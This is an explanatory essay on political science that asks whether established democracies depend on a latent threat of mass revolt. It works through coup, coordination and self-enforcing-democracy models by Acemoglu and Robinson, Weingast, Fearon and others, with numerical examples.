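# Do established democracies depend on a standing threat of mass revolt?

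## What would it mean for a democracy to rest on a threat of revolt?

Most political scientists define a democracy as a system in which free and competitive elections, open to nearly all adults, decide who holds the highest offices. Scholars call a democracy consolidated, or established, when it has lasted so long and so securely that almost nobody expects it to break down. They disagree about what keeps these democracies going. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, traces this debate at least to the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset in 1960, and links the recent surge of interest to two decades of growing threats to democracies around the world.

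Some explanations for why established democracies last are based on factors inside the political system. Politicians may believe in the rules, or courts and legislatures may stop those who don't. Rich societies may have little to gain from a fight over power, and parties and elites may do better by taking turns in office than by trying to seize it. According to another explanation, the threat view, everyone knows that citizens could revolt if a ruler cancelled an election or refused to leave office, so no ruler tries it and citizens never have to revolt.

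The obvious difficulty with the threat view is that revolution seems least likely in the most secure democracies. *The Evolving Study of Revolution* (Beissinger 2023) reports a count in which revolutionary episodes have been more frequent since the Cold War than during it or in the first half of the twentieth century, but they happen outside these democracies. *No Other Way Out* (Goodwin 2001) lists eighteen major social revolutions between 1789 and 1989, from France to Eastern Europe, none of which overthrew a long-established democracy. This record might suggest that the threat is imaginary.

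That conclusion does not follow, because a threat that works is never carried out and so leaves the same record as no threat at all. If every passenger on a tram line buys a ticket, the inspectors write no fines all year. The passengers may fear the inspectors, but they may also think it right to pay, or their employers may buy their passes. If the inspectors are what makes people pay, they are a latent threat, which is a threat that shapes behaviour although nobody carries it out, because the people it targets comply. To find out whether the inspectors matter, the tram company would have to withdraw them, let the passengers know, and count the tickets.

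We can learn almost nothing from a century without revolt about whether a country's citizens would revolt if its rulers broke the basic rules. Suppose, for illustration, that the rulers have a one in a thousand chance of breaking those rules each year. If citizens would revolt against nine in ten breaches, the yearly chance of a revolt in defence of the rules is 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.0009, and the country has about a 91 per cent chance of going a century without one. If citizens would revolt against only one breach in a hundred, the chance of a century without such a revolt is 99.9 per cent. To tell the two kinds of country apart, we would need to see how citizens respond to breaches, and established democracies have few breaches to observe.

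Elections also give people an easier way to remove a government they dislike, which takes away much of the ordinary motive for revolution. Both sides of the argument can accept this, because it explains why citizens do not rise against governments they can vote out, but not what they would do if they could no longer vote them out. The threat view concerns the second case, in which people would revolt against those who had overthrown the democracy. The political scientist Karen Remmer writes that democracies "are overthrown by elite conspiracies, not popular revolt", but the fact that popular revolts seldom destroy democracies is no evidence on whether the fear of revolt protects them.

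### What "consolidated" means

Schedler's *What Is Democratic Consolidation?* (1998) distinguishes five concepts that scholars call "consolidation", including avoiding outright breakdown and preventing slower erosion. Even when the term refers to avoiding outright breakdown, scholars define it differently. In *Our Argument* (2006), the chapter that sets out their theory of democracy, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson call a democracy consolidated if its institutions endure through time. Past survival is easy to observe, but a fragile democracy can last for decades by luck.

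Schedler (1997), in *Expected Stability*, proposed instead that a democracy is consolidated when its risk of breakdown is very low. In practice, this means that politicians, the public and outside experts all expect it to last. Consolidation under this definition is a matter of degree and depends on judgments that can turn out wrong. The definition also works better than some popular tests in difficult cases. For instance, a test that counts peaceful handovers of power would exclude a democracy in which one party keeps winning fairly.

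Other scholars reserve the word for democracies whose rules are generally accepted. Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan, two leading students of democratic transitions, ask whether an overwhelming majority believes, even in a severe crisis, that political change must come through democratic procedures. This definition may suit other questions, but acceptance of the rules is one of the rival explanations for why democracies last, so using it here would rule out the threat view before anyone had looked at the evidence. Schedler objected on similar grounds to all definitions that include a supposed cause of the thing they define.

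For this question, then, a consolidated or established democracy is one that has lasted long enough, and securely enough, that informed people think its breakdown very unlikely. The rich democracies are the standard examples. *Debate* (2022), an exchange on why democracies survive, uses evidence from 1920 to 2019 to argue that democracies in the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy states, have faced less risk than commentators often suggest. Breakdown is still possible, though, and Schedler warned against being too sure that a democracy is safe because it faces no serious challenges, since analysts who declare this have usually decided already which events count as serious.

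### What citizens could do

The threat view relies on a distinction Acemoglu and Robinson draw between two sources of political power. De jure power comes from political rules. For example, the Labour Party governed Britain at the time Acemoglu and Robinson were writing because it had won an election. De facto power is what a group can do by force or, more broadly, by disruption. Citizens of a democracy have de jure power because they can vote. The dispute is over whether their votes would still give them power if they had no de facto power behind those votes.

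That de facto power is their revolt capacity: what they could do if they acted together. "Revolt" runs together several quite different things.

Armed insurrection depends on weapons and organisation, and even more on the army the rebels face. Writing about undemocratic regimes, Acemoglu and Robinson concede that citizens pose a real threat only when several unlikely conditions hold at once: people overcome the wish to leave the risk to others, their organisation becomes an effective force, and the elite cannot use the military to suppress them. Mass protest depends on numbers. ZNetwork's interview *What Does Revolution Mean in the 21st Century* describes movements that gather as many people as possible in a city centre to disrupt government, and calls this the predominant form of revolution today. The line between armed and unarmed revolt is often hard to draw. Beissinger cites Yugoslavia,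 Syria, South Africa, Libya and Ukraine as cases that crossed or blurred it.

A strike needs no weapons or crowds, but the strikers must do work that the ruler or the economy cannot do without. A general strike brought down Sudan's president Jaafar Nimeiry, according to a report on what happens after civil resistance movements win (ICNC 2021). A brief period of democracy followed, but the entrenched power of the military and other elites then returned the country to dictatorship, so removing the ruler was not enough to secure democracy. Refusing to pay taxes hurts only a ruler who depends on them, since one with oil revenue or willing lenders can wait for the refusal to end.

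These powers can disappear separately. A better-equipped army makes insurrection hopeless but leaves strikes as damaging as before, while an economy that needs few workers makes strikes less damaging without making insurrection any harder. Anyone who claims that citizens have lost the means to revolt therefore needs to say which means they have lost.

Refusal by officials and soldiers belongs in a separate category. Rulers need other people to count ballots, arrest opponents and clear squares, and those people can refuse. Refusal often accompanies protest, since a large crowd forces soldiers to decide whether to shoot. But an election official can also refuse to falsify a count, or a general to move his troops, when no one is protesting. Counting refusal as a form of revolt would make every failed power grab in which an officer disobeyed look like proof of the threat view, while counting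 it simply as institutional strength would ignore any influence the public had on the officer. Researchers therefore have to find out in each case whether the officer acted out of duty, out of self-interest, or because of what he expected the public to do.

### Why capacity is not yet a threat

The threat of revolt is a belief, shared by rulers and citizens, that enough people would act together to remove a ruler who broke the rules. The capacity to revolt does not deter rulers without that belief. Citizens might have the numbers to paralyse the state, but if each expects the others to stay at home, the ruler has nothing to fear. And if their capacity withered without anyone noticing, rulers would still behave well because they believed in the threat.

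Citizens with the capacity to revolt pose a threat only if they can solve a coordination problem, because each will act only if he or she expects enough others to act too. A class whose lecturer hasn't appeared faces a small version of this problem. Everyone would rather leave, but anyone who leaves alone risks being marked absent if the lecturer turns up, so everyone stays. If the students share a custom that the class goes home after fifteen minutes, they all leave then. They wanted to leave all along, but the custom gives each student a reason to expect the others to leave at that moment.

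*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 2014, first published in 1997) treats the defence of rights against officials as this kind of problem. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) argues that the election calendar can do for citizens roughly what the fifteen-minute custom does for the class.

### What the revolt would be for

People might revolt to gain redistribution or to defend democratic rules. In *Our Argument*, the citizens are mostly poor, the elite are mostly rich, and the citizens stand to gain redistribution. The chapter quotes J. R. Stephens, a campaigner for the vote in 1839, who called universal suffrage a "knife and fork question". A revolt in defence of the rules is triggered by a cancelled election or a ruler who ignores an electoral defeat, and it can unite people who otherwise disagree, including about how much to tax the rich.

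In *Inequality and Democratic Survival*, a preliminary conference paper, Ansell and Samuels (2015) argue that whether democracy lasts depends on competition between economic elites over taxes and spending, and that the poor are "largely irrelevant" to the contest. They find that democratic collapse is associated with inequality in landholding but not with inequality in incomes. If they are right, elites in established democracies have little reason to overthrow the system out of fear of the poor. Their argument does not address what millions of people, poor or comfortable, would do if a president abolished elections, though it can easily be mistaken for evidence about that kind of revolt too.

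What sustains a democracy may differ from what created it. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites in many countries gave up power because they feared revolution, and cite Sweden, where suffrage reform came without a revolution but under the threat of one. They explain consolidation separately, with a coup as the main danger. Similarly, a pension scheme that a trade union won by striking may last fifty years, long after the union has dissolved, because pension law protects it. Conversely, a democracy that a few party leaders negotiated in private, without mass protest, might survive today only because its citizens would fight for it.

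### Where the two views part

In either view a democracy may be self-enforcing, meaning that those able to break the rules find it in their interest to keep them, with no outside enforcer. This matters, Fearon points out, because no third party stands above a country to make its rulers hold elections. But the interest in keeping the rules can have several sources. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) presents a model in which ruling elites adopt elections as the best way to share power among themselves, with no threat of rebellion from citizens. Norms are harder to assign to one view or the other. Shame could keep a ruler from rigging an election even without a threat of revolt, but citizens who would be ashamed to let him get away with it restrain him because they might act. Showing that people in old democracies hold strong democratic values therefore does not settle the dispute, since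 citizens' values may restrain rulers through the threat of revolt.

The two views differ most sharply over a hypothetical case. Suppose citizens lost their capacity to revolt and everyone knew it, but all else stayed the same, including parties, courts, incomes, beliefs about right and wrong, and the willingness of officials and soldiers to refuse orders. Someone who holds the threat view should expect rulers to stop complying, perhaps after some delay, while someone who credits norms, institutions, wealth and elite interests should expect no change. It is also possible that fear of revolt is only one of the reasons rulers comply, in which case losing it would make breakdown more likely but not certain.

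Non-compliance could take several forms. In a coup, soldiers or other insiders seize power from the elected government. In an incumbent takeover, an elected leader ends democracy from within by cancelling elections, rigging them or denying voters a real choice. In hollowing out, elections happen, parliaments sit and governments even change, but what citizens want has less and less influence on what the state does. A test based only on whether elections still took place would miss this third form.

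Historical cases don't provide a clean test, because it is hard to find one in which citizens lost the power to revolt and everything else stayed the same. Unions that can no longer strike may also become unable to sustain a political party. A losing party may accept defeat today partly because the winners know that its supporters could fill the streets. If so, the bargain between elites already depends partly on mass power, and removing that power would change the bargain too. It would be strong evidence against the threat view if a country's citizens visibly lost the means to resist and its governments still went on losing elections and leaving office for decades. It would be strong evidence against the other view if rulers kept the rules while citizens were strong and dropped them once citizens were weak, although the parties, the courts and the army had changed little.

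## Does a theory in which revolt created democracy imply that revolt must sustain it?

In Acemoglu and Robinson's account of how democracy begins, a rich elite rules the country. In most years the citizens are too disorganised to threaten it, but a war, a failed harvest or a depression can briefly make revolution possible. The elite can promise to share its wealth, but the citizens know it will have little reason to keep its promise once the danger has passed. It can also use force, which is costly and may fail. If the citizens don't believe the promises and repression costs too much, the elite gives them the vote, because a majority that can vote can set policy itself in later years. *Our Argument* quotes the British prime minister Earl Grey, who told Parliament in 1831 that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

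Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that fear of revolt produced the vote doesn't imply that fear of revolt protects it, because their argument works only if the threat is temporary. If citizens could revolt in any year they liked, an elite that broke its promises would face a revolution the following year. It would therefore keep them, and the citizens would get the policies they wanted without voting. They demand the vote because they have power now and expect to lose it. A tenant who has the upper hand for one month, while half the building stands empty, has a similar reason to sign a lease that fixes the rent for years.

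On this reading, democracy replaces a standing threat of revolt. The threat may persist after the first free election, because the argument is only about citizens' power at the moment of transition, and they may grow stronger once they can organise openly. But if their power fades, something else has to stop the elite from taking the vote back, because citizens, unlike tenants with a lease, have no outside court to enforce the bargain.

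### What replaces the threat

Acemoglu and Robinson themselves ask why citizens should trust the vote more than any other promise, given that many democracies have collapsed. They answer that overthrowing a democracy is costly and that institutions tend to last once people have invested in them. Parties form and trade unions grow to take advantage of the new system, and their members have a reason to fight for it because they would lose what they had built if it fell. But this deters an overthrow only if the members could fight effectively, so even this explanation assumes that citizens keep some power outside the ballot box.

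The majority may also gain more control over the army than it had under the old regime. This would directly shift the balance of force in its favor, and could protect a democracy even if its citizens would never revolt.

A third protection is to limit what the majority can take from the rich. Elites who control a strong upper house or the party system have less to fear from elections. In Colombia, the Liberal and Conservative parties manipulated the electoral rules to keep left-wing parties out for most of the twentieth century. The country had one of Latin America's most durable democracies, though many people complained that it did not represent the majority. In Chile, General Pinochet's electoral rules gave conservative rural areas more than their share of seats, and Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this helped democracy to survive after him. They add that if elites go so far that democracy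 does almost nothing for the majority, it no longer settles the conflict that produced it, and the result is revolution or repression. The fear of revolution therefore sets a minimum on what a democracy must give its citizens, and that minimum would disappear if they could not revolt.

The last protection is civil society, meaning the associations, unions and movements through which citizens organise. *Our Argument* describes an organised civil society as necessary both to win democracy and to protect it, because it makes coups "easier to resist, more costly to undertake, and less likely to succeed". Mass resistance thus reappears here as a deterrent to coups. Acemoglu and Robinson's later book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) deals with how the capacity of the state and the power of society interact, according to *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions, and Inequality* (2025), a commentary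 on their work.

### When a coup pays

Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, the 2006 book to which *Our Argument* belongs, express the elite's choice as a simple condition. The citizens set a tax, and the elite either accepts it or mounts a coup. A coup ends the tax but destroys a fraction φ of everyone's income. If y is the elite's income without redistribution and T is what democracy takes from it on balance, a coup pays when

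(1 − φ)y > y − T, which is the same as φ < T/y.

Suppose the elite has an income of 100 without redistribution and 80 under democracy. A coup that ends redistribution but destroys 15 per cent of the elite's income leaves it with 85, so the elite gains. If the coup destroys 25 per cent, the elite is left with 75 and does better under democracy. The elite therefore gains only if a coup destroys less than a fifth of its income. Greater inequality raises this threshold because democracy then takes more from the rich, so even a more destructive coup may be worthwhile. This prediction can be tested against the survival record of democracies.

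If a coup would destroy more than a fifth, Acemoglu and Robinson call the democracy fully consolidated. Voters can choose the taxes they want without thinking about the army, and the book gives the OECD countries as examples. If a coup would destroy less than that, the citizens can try to prevent it by lowering taxes, but they face the same problem the elite once did, because the elite knows they may raise taxes again when the danger has passed.

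Suppose a tax cut has an even chance of lasting. If the citizens offer to abolish the tax, the elite can expect an income of 90, the average of 100 and 80. The offer works only if a coup would destroy at least a tenth of the elite's income. If a coup would destroy between a tenth and a fifth, democracy survives by making concessions, and Acemoglu and Robinson call it semi-consolidated. They cite Wantchekon's argument that parties representing most of El Salvador's citizens offered less redistribution in the 1990s because they feared provoking a coup. If a coup would destroy less than a tenth, no offer can prevent it. President Salvador Allende of Chile gave his soldiers generous pay rises and new equipment, but they still overthrew him in 1973.

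The book also has a version of the model that runs over many years, and here revolt affects the calculation in a second way. The elite suffers the damage from a coup once, but it enjoys lower taxes for as long as the new dictatorship lasts. The dictatorship ends when the citizens are again able to threaten revolution and force a return to democracy. Let q be the chance that this happens in any year, and let β measure how much the elite values next year's income relative to this year's. A coup then pays, unless the citizens make concessions, when

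φ < (T/y) / (1 − β(1 − q)).

If T/y is again 0.2 and β is 0.9, a 40 per cent chance each year that the citizens recover their strength means the elite gains from a coup only if it destroys less than about 43 per cent of one year's income. If the chance is 10 per cent, the limit rises to about 105 per cent, so the elite would gain even from a coup that cost it a whole year's income. If the citizens could never threaten revolution again, the limit would be 200 per cent. Citizens can therefore deter a coup without resisting it when it happens, as long as the plotters expect the dictatorship to be short.

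The elite's incentive to stage a coup also changes over time. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2000), an earlier version of the model, the economy moves in and out of recession, and a coup is more attractive during a recession because the elite has less income to lose. A coup that destroys 40 per cent of a year's income costs the elite 40 when its income is 100, but only 28 when a recession has cut its income to 70. The taxes the elite hopes to avoid in later years are the same in both cases. The paper cites the coups in Brazil in 1964, Chile in 1973 and Argentina in 1976, which all came in hard economic times.

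### How much of the cost comes from citizens?

The model represents the damage from a coup as a single number, which doesn't show who does the damage. But who does it determines whether a democracy depends on the threat of revolt. The invented figures below describe two countries where the elite would gain 20 from a coup, as in the example above, and lose 25.

| Loss to the elite from a coup | Country A | Country B |
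|---|---|---|
| Strikes and popular resistance | 10 | 3 |
| Lost trade and investment | 8 | 12 |
| Fighting or disobedience within the army | 4 | 5 |
| Foreign sanctions | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 25 |
| Total if citizens could not resist | 15 | 22 |

Both countries are fully consolidated by Acemoglu and Robinson's definition, and an observer would see no coups in either. But if citizens lost the ability to resist, a coup would become worthwhile in country A but not in country B, so only country A fits the threat view.

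Several of Acemoglu and Robinson's own arguments suggest that real democracies have something in common with country B. They expect coups to cost more in countries that trade heavily, and they thought that the end of the Cold War might bring stronger sanctions against governments that repress their people. *Electoral Reversals*, a study of more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001, uses dependence on foreign aid to measure Western pressure to hold elections after 1990. This pressure could shorten a dictatorship even where the local population was helpless. It is probably weaker against a large, rich democracy that needs no aid, so evidence from aid recipients is of little use for judging the countries at issue here.

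The rows of the table are also less separate than they look. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that coups hurt elites who own factories or depend on skilled work more than they hurt landowners, because business relies on cooperation in the workplace and in trade. Workers can therefore cause part of the "lost trade and investment" by refusing to cooperate. Foreign governments may impose sanctions because they have seen crowds in the streets, and soldiers may disobey because they don't want to fire on those crowds. If the public became powerless, the other deterrents to a coup might weaken too, and country B could be closer to country A than the table suggests.

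The models can't settle the question because they leave out an uprising against the coup itself, which is central to the threat view. In the 2000 paper, revolutions can start only under dictatorship and coups only under democracy, so the poor cannot revolt immediately after a coup. In the book, every new dictatorship also begins with a period without revolt. These assumptions keep the mathematics manageable, but any immediate resistance is then included in φ and not modelled separately, so the models can't show that consolidated democracies survive without the fear of such an uprising.

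Popular strength can also make a coup more likely. *Our Argument* notes that soldiers and elites may seize power during political turmoil because they fear a further move to the left or even a revolution. A powerful labour movement gives them a reason to act quickly. Whether citizens' strength protects democracy therefore depends partly on what the elite expects them to do with it. A movement that would strike only to defend elections helps deter a coup, but if it might also confiscate property, elites have more to fear from leaving democracy in place.

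### Captured democracy

So far the elite has had to either accept the majority's policies or overthrow the system. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) consider an elite that can leave elections in place and spend money to offset the vote, for example by bribing officials, capturing political parties or paying for paramilitaries.

In this model, the elite and the citizens compete for power each year. The elite's power depends on how much its members spend. The citizens' power depends partly on how well they happen to organise that year, which is random, and they get a fixed bonus if the country is a democracy. Citizens could spend money too, but in equilibrium they don't, because each would gain only a little from winning and prefers to leave the expense to others. Members of the elite do spend, because the group is small and each of them stands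 to gain a great deal. The winning side chooses this year's economic institutions, such as labour market rules, and next year's political system.

Suppose the elite has ten members, each unit of money buys one unit of power, and democracy gives the citizens 20 extra units of power. Each member of the elite then spends two more units of money under democracy than under dictatorship, which cancels the citizens' gain, and the elite wins as often as it did under dictatorship. The offset is complete only if the elite's money buys as much power in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If it buys less, the elite wins less often in a democracy, but the vote still changes policy by less than one would expect from the number of voters.

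Acemoglu and Robinson then assume that political institutions are harder to change than economic ones. This can produce what they call captured democracy, in which elections survive but economic institutions still favour the elite. Their main illustration of power offsetting the vote is the American South after the Civil War. Emancipation and the vote should have transformed the lives of former slaves, but landowners kept a system of large plantations and cheap labour through limits on workers' mobility, intimidation, lynching and, eventually, the removal of the vote. The case shows how far private power can undo a formal right, but it is an imperfect example of a democracy that stayed intact, since so many black Southerners lost the vote.

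Captured democracy is relevant to whether democracy needs the threat of revolt because it resembles hollowing out. An elite that can get its way under elections doesn't need a coup.

The model also allows democracy to be permanent if the citizens' bonus is so large that they would win even in their worst year if the elite spent nothing. No member of the elite then has a reason to start spending. Suppose the bonus is 20 and the random part of the citizens' power, which is negative in years when they are unusually disorganised, never falls below −10. The citizens' power is then always at least 10, and democracy can be permanent. Now suppose that strikes and protests lose their force, so that the random part can fall to −30. In a bad year the citizens' power would be −10, the elite could win without spending anything, and paying for influence might become worthwhile. In this model, a democracy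 can therefore be safe without anyone revolting and still depend on a minimum of popular strength. Even when the bonus is large enough for permanent democracy, there may be another equilibrium in which the elite keeps spending and sometimes wins, so the outcome also depends on expectations.

### Armies with interests of their own

The coup models assume that the army does what the elite wants. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) drops that assumption. An elite that builds a strong army to repress the citizens risks the army taking power for itself. The elite can pay the soldiers enough to keep them loyal, or save the money and accept the risk.

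If democracy arrives anyway, the new government inherits the army, and the soldiers know that it will cut their numbers and privileges as soon as it safely can. The government can raise their pay now, but it can't credibly promise not to make those cuts later, and the raise may not make up for losing the chance to rule. The danger of a coup is therefore greatest in the early years and disappears once the government has reformed the army. A foreign enemy can reduce the danger, because a government that needs its army for defence has its own reasons to keep it strong, so the soldiers can believe its promises.

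Acemoglu and colleagues contrast Costa Rica, which disbanded its army in 1949 and has remained a democracy, with Guatemala and El Salvador, where armies that elites had built for repression set up dictatorships of their own. If the army explains the difference, a democracy can become secure because nobody is left who could mount a coup, whether or not its citizens would revolt. But *Our Argument* credits Costa Rica's stability partly to another difference from its neighbours, a large middle class of small coffee farmers who had little interest in heavy redistribution and so gave the rich less to fear.

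Even a complete reform of the army prevents only a coup. Soldiers who always obey the elected government may also obey a president who cancels the next election.

### Democracies with few outsiders

In *Dynamics of Political Systems*, Buchheim and Ulbricht (2018) propose that a full democracy survives because its citizens have no reason to revolt. Their model divides each country's people into insiders, who share political power, and outsiders, who don't. Outsiders decide whether to join a revolt, which is more likely to succeed when more of them join and when the regime is weaker. Insiders can prevent a revolt by giving outsiders a share of power. Once nearly everyone is an insider, too few outsiders remain to threaten the system.

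In this model, outsiders can't observe how strong a regime is, so they judge by whether it has survived. A young democracy looks weak because it usually began when the old regime was in trouble, and its apparent weakness may encourage a small, well-organised group to try to overthrow it. Each year it survives makes the next attempt look less promising.

Buchheim and Ulbricht fitted the model to data on political regimes in 155 countries from 1946 to 2010. In the data, compared with the most autocratic states, full democracies were about a fifth as likely to change regime, and regimes in the middle were up to four times as likely. New regimes of all kinds were about three times as likely to fall to a revolt as regimes more than ten years old. In the fitted model, reforms that gave power to between 75 and 85 per cent of the population failed within 25 periods more than 80 per cent of the time.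 When the first reform included more than 95 per cent of the population, the failure rate was 12 per cent.

These last figures come from simulations. The historical data are less informative about mass revolt than the word "revolt" suggests, because Buchheim and Ulbricht use it for every violent or forced takeover by domestic groups, including coups and struggles between factions. The low rate in full democracies therefore shows that domestic groups of any kind rarely overthrow them by force. This could be because there are few discontented outsiders or, equally, because plotters don't act when they expect the public to resist.

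In the model, revolt is only a danger to a full democracy, so such a democracy could only become safer if citizens lost all capacity to revolt. The threat view implies the opposite, and it disputes an assumption on which the model's conclusion depends. Buchheim and Ulbricht define insiders as people whom the system protects from losing their political power, and they treat the extension of the vote as a commitment that is hard to reverse. If a ruler could expel most of the insiders, a full democracy with few outsiders might soon have millions, and its safety would depend on what those millions could do.

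No such ruler appears in the other models either. Elites, soldiers or excluded groups may attack the government from outside, but the elected government carries out the wishes of the majority, and no politician tries to stay in office after losing. Fearon therefore objects that such models do not explain elections, because they assume that those who win office will let the voters remove them.

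## How could citizens who never rebel make rulers obey elections?

Weingast begins with a ruler that the coup models leave out, one who already holds power and may use it against the people he governs. This ruler, the sovereign, faces two groups of citizens. In each period he can respect both groups' rights or violate those of one or both, and each group then decides whether to challenge him or put up with it. A group loses something by challenging him, and as Fearon summarises the game, only a joint challenge can reverse the violation. The sovereign's obvious strategy is to violate one group's rights and keep the other group content.

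Suppose each group has an income of 10 a year when the sovereign respects its rights. He takes 4 from group A and gives 1 of it to group B. If both groups challenge him, A gets its money back, B gives up its share, and each pays 2 to mount the challenge. B then ends the year with 8, compared with 11 if it doesn't join. If only this year matters, B should stay out, and A, which can't win alone, should give in.

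B may decide differently if it looks further ahead. Suppose both groups expect that if either lets the other down, neither will ever help again, and the sovereign will then take 4 from each of them every year. Suppose also that each year B has to wait for income reduces its value to B by a tenth. Staying at home is worth 11 this year and 54 over all later years, a total of 65. Joining A is worth 8 this year and 90 later, a total of 98. B therefore defends A out of self-interest. The sovereign can work this out, so he leaves both groups alone and nobody has to challenge him.

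This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by acting differently if the others don't. But the game has other equilibria. If A expects no help from B, a challenge would fail and leave A 2 worse off, so the sovereign can rob A every year and share the proceeds with B. Weingast thinks this asymmetry is why citizens find it so hard to police a ruler without an agreed line that he must not cross.

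Citizens may also defend one another while leaving other people out. According to *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, a study of the early United States, American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except in disputes over slavery. The study adds that the Civil War removed that source of division and allowed self-enforcing democracy to re-emerge for white men.

### The price of a credible threat

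Fearon's first model extends the game to any number of citizens, who may be individuals or organised groups. In each period the ruler controls a pie worth v. He gives an amount xᵢ to each citizen i and keeps the rest. Everyone sees who got what, and each citizen then decides whether to protest. Protesting lowers a citizen's payoff by c. If enough citizens protest, a new ruler takes over and the old one gets nothing from then on. The discount factor δ, like β in the coup model, is the weight everyone gives to the next period relative to this one.

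The citizens have a shared understanding of what each of them should receive, and if the ruler gives anyone less, they all protest. They have a collective reputation for doing so. If they ever fail to protest when they should, everyone expects them to stay passive for good, and the ruler keeps the whole pie. This arrangement can last if it meets two conditions:

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ δv

xᵢ ≥ c(1 − δ)/δ for every citizen i.

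The first condition is that the ruler must not gain by taking everything. Suppose the pie is 100, there are ten groups, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. A ruler who seizes the pie gets 100 once and then loses office. If he gives the groups 90 in total, he keeps 10 in every period, which is worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100, so he has no reason to seize the pie. If they demanded 95, he would keep only 5 per period, worth 50, and would seize the pie instead. The groups can therefore get at most 90, or 9 each.

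The second condition is that the groups must be willing to protest. A group that receives 9 per period has a future income from the bargain worth 0.9 × 9/0.1, or 81, so it will accept a cost of up to 81 to preserve it. If a protest costs each group 80, the threat is credible and the ruler pays out. If it costs 82, the groups would rather lose the bargain than protest, and the ruler, knowing this, keeps the pie. There are no protests in either case, so an observer would only see what the groups receive fall from 9 each to nothing.

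The groups' patience matters a great deal. With a discount factor of 0.5, they could get only 5 each and would give up at most 5 to protest. Fearon suggests that the discount factor could also represent the ruler's chance of surviving a rival's coup. A ruler who expects to lose office soon anyway has less to lose by stealing, so frequent coups make it harder for citizens to control him.

A higher cost of protest doesn't necessarily leave everyone with nothing, because the bargain can also cover only some of the groups, provided they are numerous enough to remove the ruler by themselves. With the same pie and discount factor, the two conditions give these limits:

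| Groups in the bargain | Most that each can receive | Highest cost of protest that each would bear |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 81 |
| 5 | 18 | 162 |
| 2 | 45 | 405 |

If the cost of protest rose to 150, ten groups with equal shares could no longer constrain the ruler. Five groups could, if five were enough to depose him, but the other five would get nothing. Fearon compares this outcome to dictatorships in which the ruler needs the support of a few groups, such as the military and large landowners. Raising the cost of protest can therefore reduce the number of groups a government has to satisfy before it frees the government from having to satisfy any.

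These models assume that the ruler cares only about how much of the pie he gets. He has no conscience, no party that hopes to win again and no court that might stop him, so he stops sharing as soon as the threat of revolt disappears. Fearon defends the assumption by noting that liberal thinkers since John Locke have not relied on virtuous leaders, because the temptations of power are strong and because almost any faction in a bitter contest could persuade itself that it was right to keep the other side out of office. That is a good reason not to count on virtue, but it does not show that virtue, parties and courts are too weak to restrain rulers. The model shows that a democracy could depend entirely on a threat nobody has seen, but it does not establish how many democracies do.

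### Would anyone notice who stayed at home?

If half the citizens can remove the ruler, the other half would prefer to let them do it. In the model, the other half turn out too because they fear losing the collective reputation, which survives only if everyone takes part. Fearon doubts that this could work in a large population, where nobody would notice one person staying at home. He considers several ways around the problem, such as putting only enough citizens on call in each period to depose the ruler. Those citizens would still need to know that others had noticed whether they came.

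Protest may also become safer as more people join. Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, mention reports that the Syrian government ordered its snipers to shoot ten people at each protest. Each protester's risk of being shot would then have been one in ten in a crowd of 100 but one in a thousand in a crowd of 10,000. Fearon adds that joining a very large protest may even be fun, and gives Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004 as an example. If protesters lose nothing by taking part once the crowd is large enough to depose the ruler, the second condition no longer applies. The groups in the example would then defend their 9 each, however dangerous it was to protest alone.

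This changes how a ruler can escape the threat. When protest is always costly, he can raise the cost above 81. When large protests are safe, heavier sentences for small groups of demonstrators don't help him against a crowd that has already formed, so he has to make large crowds dangerous too or prevent them from forming. Preventing them may be easy, because someone who expects everyone else to stay home still faces the full cost of going out.

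All of Fearon's models have one equilibrium in which everyone stays at home and another in which citizens constrain the ruler, and the models don't determine which one a country ends up in. He looks for clues in the spread of democracy. The share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost a half between 1989 and 1992, and 18 of the 31 transitions in those years took place outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It is unlikely that so many countries passed some threshold of income or equality at the same time. He thinks it more plausible that people who saw others coordinate against a dictator came to expect the same at home. That fits the timing, but Western governments also began to press harder for elections in those years, and the spread of new democracies is at best indirect evidence about why old ones last.

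A third way round the problem is to treat the "citizens" as a few organisations that can already get their members to act. Fearon suggests unions, civic associations and branches of government other than the executive. Little and colleagues likewise say the citizens in their model could be elites who can remove a leader or bring their followers onto the streets.

This makes the theory more realistic and weakens the case that democracy depends on mass revolt. If the ten groups are unions, churches and professional associations, their threat consists largely of what their members could do together. But the same equations apply if the groups are a supreme court, a legislature, the governors of several provinces and the army command. In that case officials restrain one another, and the public may not matter at all. The mathematics shows that somebody must be able to punish a ruler who has no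 other motive to comply, but whether the public fills that role has to be determined for each country.

### Why a frightened ruler would still need to hold elections

If citizens can make a ruler share benefits by threatening to revolt whenever they get less than they are due, it isn't clear why they would need elections. Fearon raises this difficulty for earlier theories. He argues that in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a dictator with the median income would set the same taxes as the voters. In the political scientist Adam Przeworski's theory, rival parties accept defeat because they may win later, and Fearon argues that a coin toss could replace the election. His own explanation starts from the fact that citizens know much less about what the government does than his first model assumes.

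In Fearon's second model, citizens see only their own share. Suppose a ruler secretly stops paying one pensioner out of millions. She knows he has cheated her, but her neighbours have received their pensions and have no reason to protest. She can't remove him alone, so he keeps her money and loses nothing. Since he could do this to any citizen, no citizen can rely on being paid. Fearon proves that if citizens respond only to their own latest share, the ruler keeps everything in the only peaceful equilibrium.

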